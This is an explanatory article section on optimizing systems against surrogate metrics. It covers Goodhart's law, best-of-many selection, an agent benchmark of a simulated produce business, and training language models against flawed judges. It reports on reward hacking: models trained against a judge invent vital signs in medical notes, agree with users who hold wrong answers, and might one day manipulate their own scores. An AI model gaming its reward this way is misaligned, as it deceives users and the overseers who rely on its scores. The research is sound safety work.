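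Evidence on periods longer than a few months is mostly observational. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* summarizes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, which estimates that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered scores on closed-book exams, with further losses on entrance exams. It also cites colonoscopy data in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed in the clinics, and students who take up AI may differ from those who don't. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British schools that found immediate benefits from supervised AI tutoring, proposes a more direct approach in which each student stays on one kind of support for several months and then takes an outside exam.

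## Optimizing a system against a surrogate

So far, the surrogate has mostly been used to evaluate a change that was already designed. It needs a more reliable link to the outcome when it is used as a reward, either in training or in choosing the best of many versions. The GPT-4o update used surrogates in both ways. Optimizing for a high score favors versions whose scores overstate their effect on the outcome, and it can find ways of raising the surrogate that never occurred in the historical data.

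### The best of 100 candidates

In the free-time model, each extra unit of early use lowers the long-term outcome by 0.1, but an index fitted across users predicts a gain of 0.2. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions whose effects on early use average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and A/B tests large enough to measure each effect exactly. Launching a version at random would not change the long-term outcome on average, because the versions that lower early use offset the harm from those that raise it. The version with the highest index score raises early use by about 1.25. The index predicts that this version will raise the long-term outcome by 0.25, but launching it would lower the outcome by 0.125.

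| Candidates | Top scorer's gain in early use | Forecast | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | +0.15 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 1.25 | +0.25 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | +0.39 | −0.19 |

The developer sees only the forecast, which improves as the search grows while the product gets worse.

Even when the index is right on average, the winner's curse described earlier causes a milder problem. Suppose that the candidates' true effects and the errors in their forecasts both have a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest forecast among 100 candidates is then about 0.18. Picking that candidate still helps, but its true effect is only about half its forecast.

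Selecting on a surrogate also affects what people propose. Bibaut and colleagues cite research on cancer drugs which found that slow outcomes can push scientists towards treatments they can evaluate quickly. A product team that has to show results within a week has the same reason to avoid ideas whose benefits appear in the sixth month.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" to control something. The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law that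 call for different remedies.

The simplest form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, comes from noise. A high score reflects partly the goal and partly error, so the top-scoring option falls short of its score, as with the forecast of 0.18 that was worth 0.09. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because a statistician can shrink each forecast towards the average. Shrinking corrects the size of the forecasts, and also their order when some are noisier than others.

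Extrapolation, or the extremal form, takes the system outside the range where anyone has observed the link. Suppose the long-term value of sending n notifications a week is 0.3n − 0.05n², and past tests covered only zero, one and two a week. The values at those points, 0, 0.25 and 0.40, lie close to a straight line with a slope of 0.2. Extending the line gives a forecast of about 2 for ten notifications a week, but the true value is −2. A person designing one more test would probably try three a week, which is the best number, but a system rewarded according to the line would send as many as it could.

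In the causal form, acting on the metric breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a model trained on a score that rewards length will write longer answers that are no better. In the early-use example, free time plays the same role as informativeness does here.

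The workshop's example of a notification every seven days is another case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 users open an app on day seven, and 75% of them are still active on day 60, compared with 10% of the rest. An alert on day seven gets 30 more users to open the app. An index fitted to the old data forecasts 0.65 × 30, or about 20, more active users on day 60. If those 30 people opened the app only to clear the alert, the true gain is near zero. Nobody could have detected this from the old data, because no user in them had received an alert on day seven.

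Gaming, or the adversarial form, involves other people or systems with their own goals. The usual example is a story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. The page administrators who reposted popular material on Facebook did something similar. A model in training could also manipulate its own score. According to the 2022 paper on overoptimization, the models it tested were too weak to do this, and its measurements might stop holding once models became capable enough.

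Over-optimizing a metric can be useless for the goal or harmful to it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of the law, and proves that the result depends on the tail of the gap between metric and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. For example, suppose a scoring system gives the top mark to any version of a system with a certain flaw, whatever its quality, and one version in 1,000 has the flaw. A search over ten versions has a 1% chance of including a flawed one. A search over 5,000 has a 99% chance, so it almost always ends with a version that is no better than a random pick. If the flaw also hurts users, the larger search does harm.

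### Choosing whom to treat

Companies also optimize who gets a change, such as which customers receive a discount. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the surrogate paradox can make this choice wrong for everybody. In one of the paper's models, a background trait adds the same amount to the surrogate and the outcome, while the treatment raises the surrogate by one point and lowers the outcome by one point. If half the people have the trait and it adds ten points, the correlation between surrogate and outcome is 0.94. A rule trained on the surrogate would treat everybody, even though the best rule would treat nobody.

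When the budget is limited, a surrogate can also send a treatment to the wrong people, even if the treatment helps everybody on both measures, because the surrogate can rank people's benefits in the wrong order. Suppose a school can afford human tutors for half of its students. For half of the students, group A, a tutor adds three points to early quiz scores and three to the later exam. For the other half, group B, a tutor adds five points to the quizzes and one to the exam. A rule based on quizzes would give all the tutors to group B, for an average gain of 0.5 exam points across the school. Assigning tutors at random would gain 1.0, and giving them all to group A would gain 1.5.

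Xu and colleagues therefore propose judging a surrogate by the decisions it produces, including whether they beat random ones. This requires data on the real outcome from people who did and didn't get the treatment. The surrogate data can come from a separate group of people, so a company could combine a small, slow trial with a larger, faster one.

### A simulated produce business

In a simulator, researchers can train a model against a surrogate and then observe the late outcome. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler that a language model runs for 90 days. Each morning, the model reads the records, orders stock and decides whether to buy emergency supplies when it can't fill a restaurant's order. Some consequences are delayed, because restaurants that receive short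 deliveries cut their orders over the following weeks. The score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter.

The first attempt at training rewarded a single skill, restocking onions, and scored each morning's order by itself. The scores rose on the business used for training, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the gains didn't carry over to other businesses. Onions share a truck with other products, and the supplier charges a fee if the truck carries too little. They also age in storage and use cash that the business needs for emergency supplies. The score left out these effects and rewarded aggressive ordering. In early prototypes, the storage dock refused up to 306 cases in a quarter.

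The researchers then graded the model on the whole quarter's profit. They restored the simulator to a morning late in an archived run, let the model finish the quarter four times, and rewarded only the attempts that beat the archived run's profit. This reward counts the fees and the waste, so it doesn't diverge from the result as the daily score did. On a business held out until the end, the trained model still lost $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained one. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be chance. The clearer change was in behavior, as the trained model reversed its decisions to protect customers once a quarter instead of about six times.

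A reward based on the right outcome can still be badly scaled. In a parallel version, Bansal and colleagues used profit in dollars as the reward and scored any run that crashed at about −$65,000. If one of four attempts crashed and the others finished about $45,000 better, each finished run looked $15,000 better than the average of the other three attempts, even if it was a poor run. After four rounds of training, 69% of attempts finished, compared with 94% under the pass-or-fail reward. Bansal and colleagues think the crash penalty had rewarded long-winded runs that finished, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

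### Training a language model against a judge

Language model developers rarely have a simulator for the outcome they want, and expert reviews are too expensive to collect for every answer, so they often train against a cheaper judge, usually another language model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of this process, in which training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The parameter β measures how strongly training favors answers the judge scores highly.

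Suppose a model gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and the judge rates that answer one point above the good one. Training raises the bad answer's share to 7% with β = 2, 36% with β = 4, and 97% with β = 8. Before training, the judge was right about 99% of the model's answers, and a developer who had experts check a random 20 of them would have an 82% chance of seeing no bad ones.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a different way to choose the answers that experts review. Their method, envelope sampling, estimates which answers might become common after training against this judge or one close to it. It samples from those answers, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. The developer uses the expert labels to correct the judge before training the model.

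They tested this on notes that a small language model wrote from transcripts of medical appointments. The judge scored how complete the notes were, and its scoring guide rewarded recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the model had invented them. They corrected the guide using eight labeled notes, taken either from the model's ordinary output or by envelope sampling. The table gives the results after 128 training updates.

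| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The judge's completeness score rose in both cases, even though one of the models had become worse. The main benefit of the new method was avoiding that damage, since quality rose by only 0.007 from its starting point. The quality ratings are also a surrogate, because they came from a stronger language model instead of physicians.

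The other experiment used trivia questions and a judge that rewarded agreement with a user who believed a wrong answer. The model's error rate was 3.1% before training, and the simple formula gives an error rate of 37.7% after training with β = 4. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels were on answers that were already right. With 256 envelope labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labeling every possible answer took about 450 draws with the new method and more than 14,000 from the ordinary output.

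These results depend on the judge being fairly close to the truth, which the researchers say a developer typically can't verify. They would help least when the judge makes errors that no expert labeler notices, such as missing harm that appears months later.

### Errors that harm and errors that help

Not every error in a reward does damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed the standard training method, policy gradient, in a simplified setting. At each moment, an answer's chances grow at a rate that depends on

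(probability of the answer) × (its score − the average score)

An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is below the current average, because training moves away from the answer anyway. An error on a very rare answer also has little effect, because the answer's probability scales its influence on training. This is consistent with the trivia experiment, where rare answers caused the trouble, because the proof requires the answer to be rarer the longer training lasts. The required probability shrinks exponentially, so an answer with 1% probability is rare enough in a short run but not in a long one.

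An error in the reward can even speed up learning. Suppose the best answer should score 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the model gives the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best one 0.1%, the mediocre answer's chances initially grow about 90 times as fast, and training can stall on it for a very long time. If a faulty reward instead scores the mediocre answer at −1, the model learns the best answer directly.

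Shang and colleagues found something similar with partial credit. They trained a small model to follow two instructions at once and gave it half a point for each. When one instruction was much easier, the model sometimes learned only that one, whereas it could learn both if it was rewarded only for following both. In other cases, partial credit worked and rewarding only complete success failed. Early measures are often a form of partial credit, such as points for finishing the first lesson of a course, so they can cause the same problem even when they are measured perfectly.

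A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will train a language model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the results with how often each reward model ranked answers correctly. They also devised versions of this accuracy measure that ignore errors likely to be harmless. These usually predicted the training results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model as the ground truth, so the correlation could differ with human preferences as the standard.

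### Where it has worked

In the best-documented success, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* chose discounts for subscribers to *The Boston Globe*. In August 2018, the researchers cut the weekly price for some digital subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks. They used six months of revenue and reading habits to predict each subscriber's revenue over three years, then learned a rule for which kinds of subscribers should get the discount. In a second experiment in 2019, they used the rule to choose among six offers, from a thank-you email to a larger discount. They estimate that the approach added $4 million to $5 million in revenue over three years, compared with the newspaper's existing practice.

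Several features of this case made it safer than most. The rule could only choose from a short list of offers, so it could not create one that raised the index and nothing else. Six-month revenue is also part of three-year revenue. And because the number of discounts was not limited, the rule needed only the right sign of the effect for each kind of subscriber, so an index that exaggerated every effect fourfold would have led to the same choices. The researchers also describe how it could have failed. If only devoted readers normally read a certain section, an offer that sent casual readers there would make them look devoted.

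Recommender systems can also learn from predictors of long-term use, if they keep checking the predictions. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) uses a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and shifts towards those that turn out well. For each item, the algorithm keeps an estimate of the signals that people's later behavior will produce, and of how uncertain that estimate is. The long-term reward is a weighted sum of these signals. The algorithm then draws a random value from each item's range of plausible rewards and recommends the item with the highest draw.

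The random draws keep the algorithm from settling too early on items that look good in the first few days. If one item has a predicted reward of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 9 with a standard deviation of 3, the second has the higher draw about 38% of the time, so the algorithm keeps collecting data on it until its range narrows. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, handles more than 50 signals that arrive over time and reports a significant impact in a large industrial recommender system. Later signals gradually replace the early forecasts, so a misleading first week does less lasting damage. But the reward is still a measure of use, and the method would optimize it just as effectively if more use made people worse off.

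### Safeguards and what they cost

**Rewards learned from experiments.** A developer can estimate the link between surrogate and outcome from past A/B tests instead of from comparisons between users. In the free-time model, a developer who knew the true slope of −0.1 would pick the candidate with the lowest early use and gain 0.125. With 100 past tests of 10,000 users per group, the estimated slope would have the wrong sign about 12% of the time, so the average gain would be about 0.095. That is still far better than a certain loss of 0.125, but it requires 100 long tests. It also does not protect against a new trick that none of the past tests included, such as the day-seven alert. Sigerson and colleagues add that an index learned from old notification tests can go out of date as the kinds of notifications change.

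**Limits on drift.** Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a smaller β makes the penalty stronger. In the earlier example, using β = 2 instead of 4 kept the bad answer at 7% instead of 36%. It would also hold a rare excellent answer to 7%, even if the judge correctly rated that answer one point higher. A company choosing among product versions can refuse any version whose early effect is larger than those in past tests. With a cap of 0.5 on the change in early use, the best of 100 candidates would lose about 0.05 instead of 0.125.

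The penalty works poorly when the judge makes enormous errors. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006/β to the penalty. If the judge overrates that answer by thousands of points, the model's average score rises sharply while its real quality stays the same.

**Withheld metrics.** A developer can leave some measures out of the reward and use them only for checking, as with the count of invented vital signs in the medical-notes experiment. The withheld measure needs different weaknesses from the reward, since a second measure of completeness would have risen along with the first. Withholding it means giving up information that could have improved the reward. Repeated use also makes the check less reliable, because a team that trains 20 versions and keeps the one that passes the withheld test has started to optimize for that test. Bansal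 and colleagues avoided this by using their sealed business only once, but that gave them just 12 quarters per model, too few to confirm a gain of $1,489.

**Re-estimation after each update.** A changed system produces behavior that the old data didn't contain, so the developer can collect new labels and refit the surrogate after each update. According to Dandapanthula and colleagues, every round requires another batch of expert labels and another training run, which is partly why they looked for a way to find the judge's errors in advance. At *The Boston Globe*, the researchers kept some randomness in who got which offer so that they could update the rule later. As a result, some subscribers got an offer that probably wasn't the best one for them. Re-estimation also takes longer when the outcome takes longer to observe, so a developer that replaces its model every month can't re-estimate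 the relationship between the surrogate and six-month use in time.

**Permanent holdouts.** A permanent holdout shows the combined effect of all the optimized versions. If the developer in the free-time model launched the best of 100 new candidates ten times in a row and the effects added up, the index would show a gain of 2.5, but the holdout would show a loss of 1.25. Besides the drawbacks described earlier, a holdout is difficult to keep separate when the system learns from its users. If the old version is trained on all users' data, it learns some of what the new version has learned. If it is trained only on the holdout's data, it may get worse because it has less to learn from, which would make the new version look better than it is.
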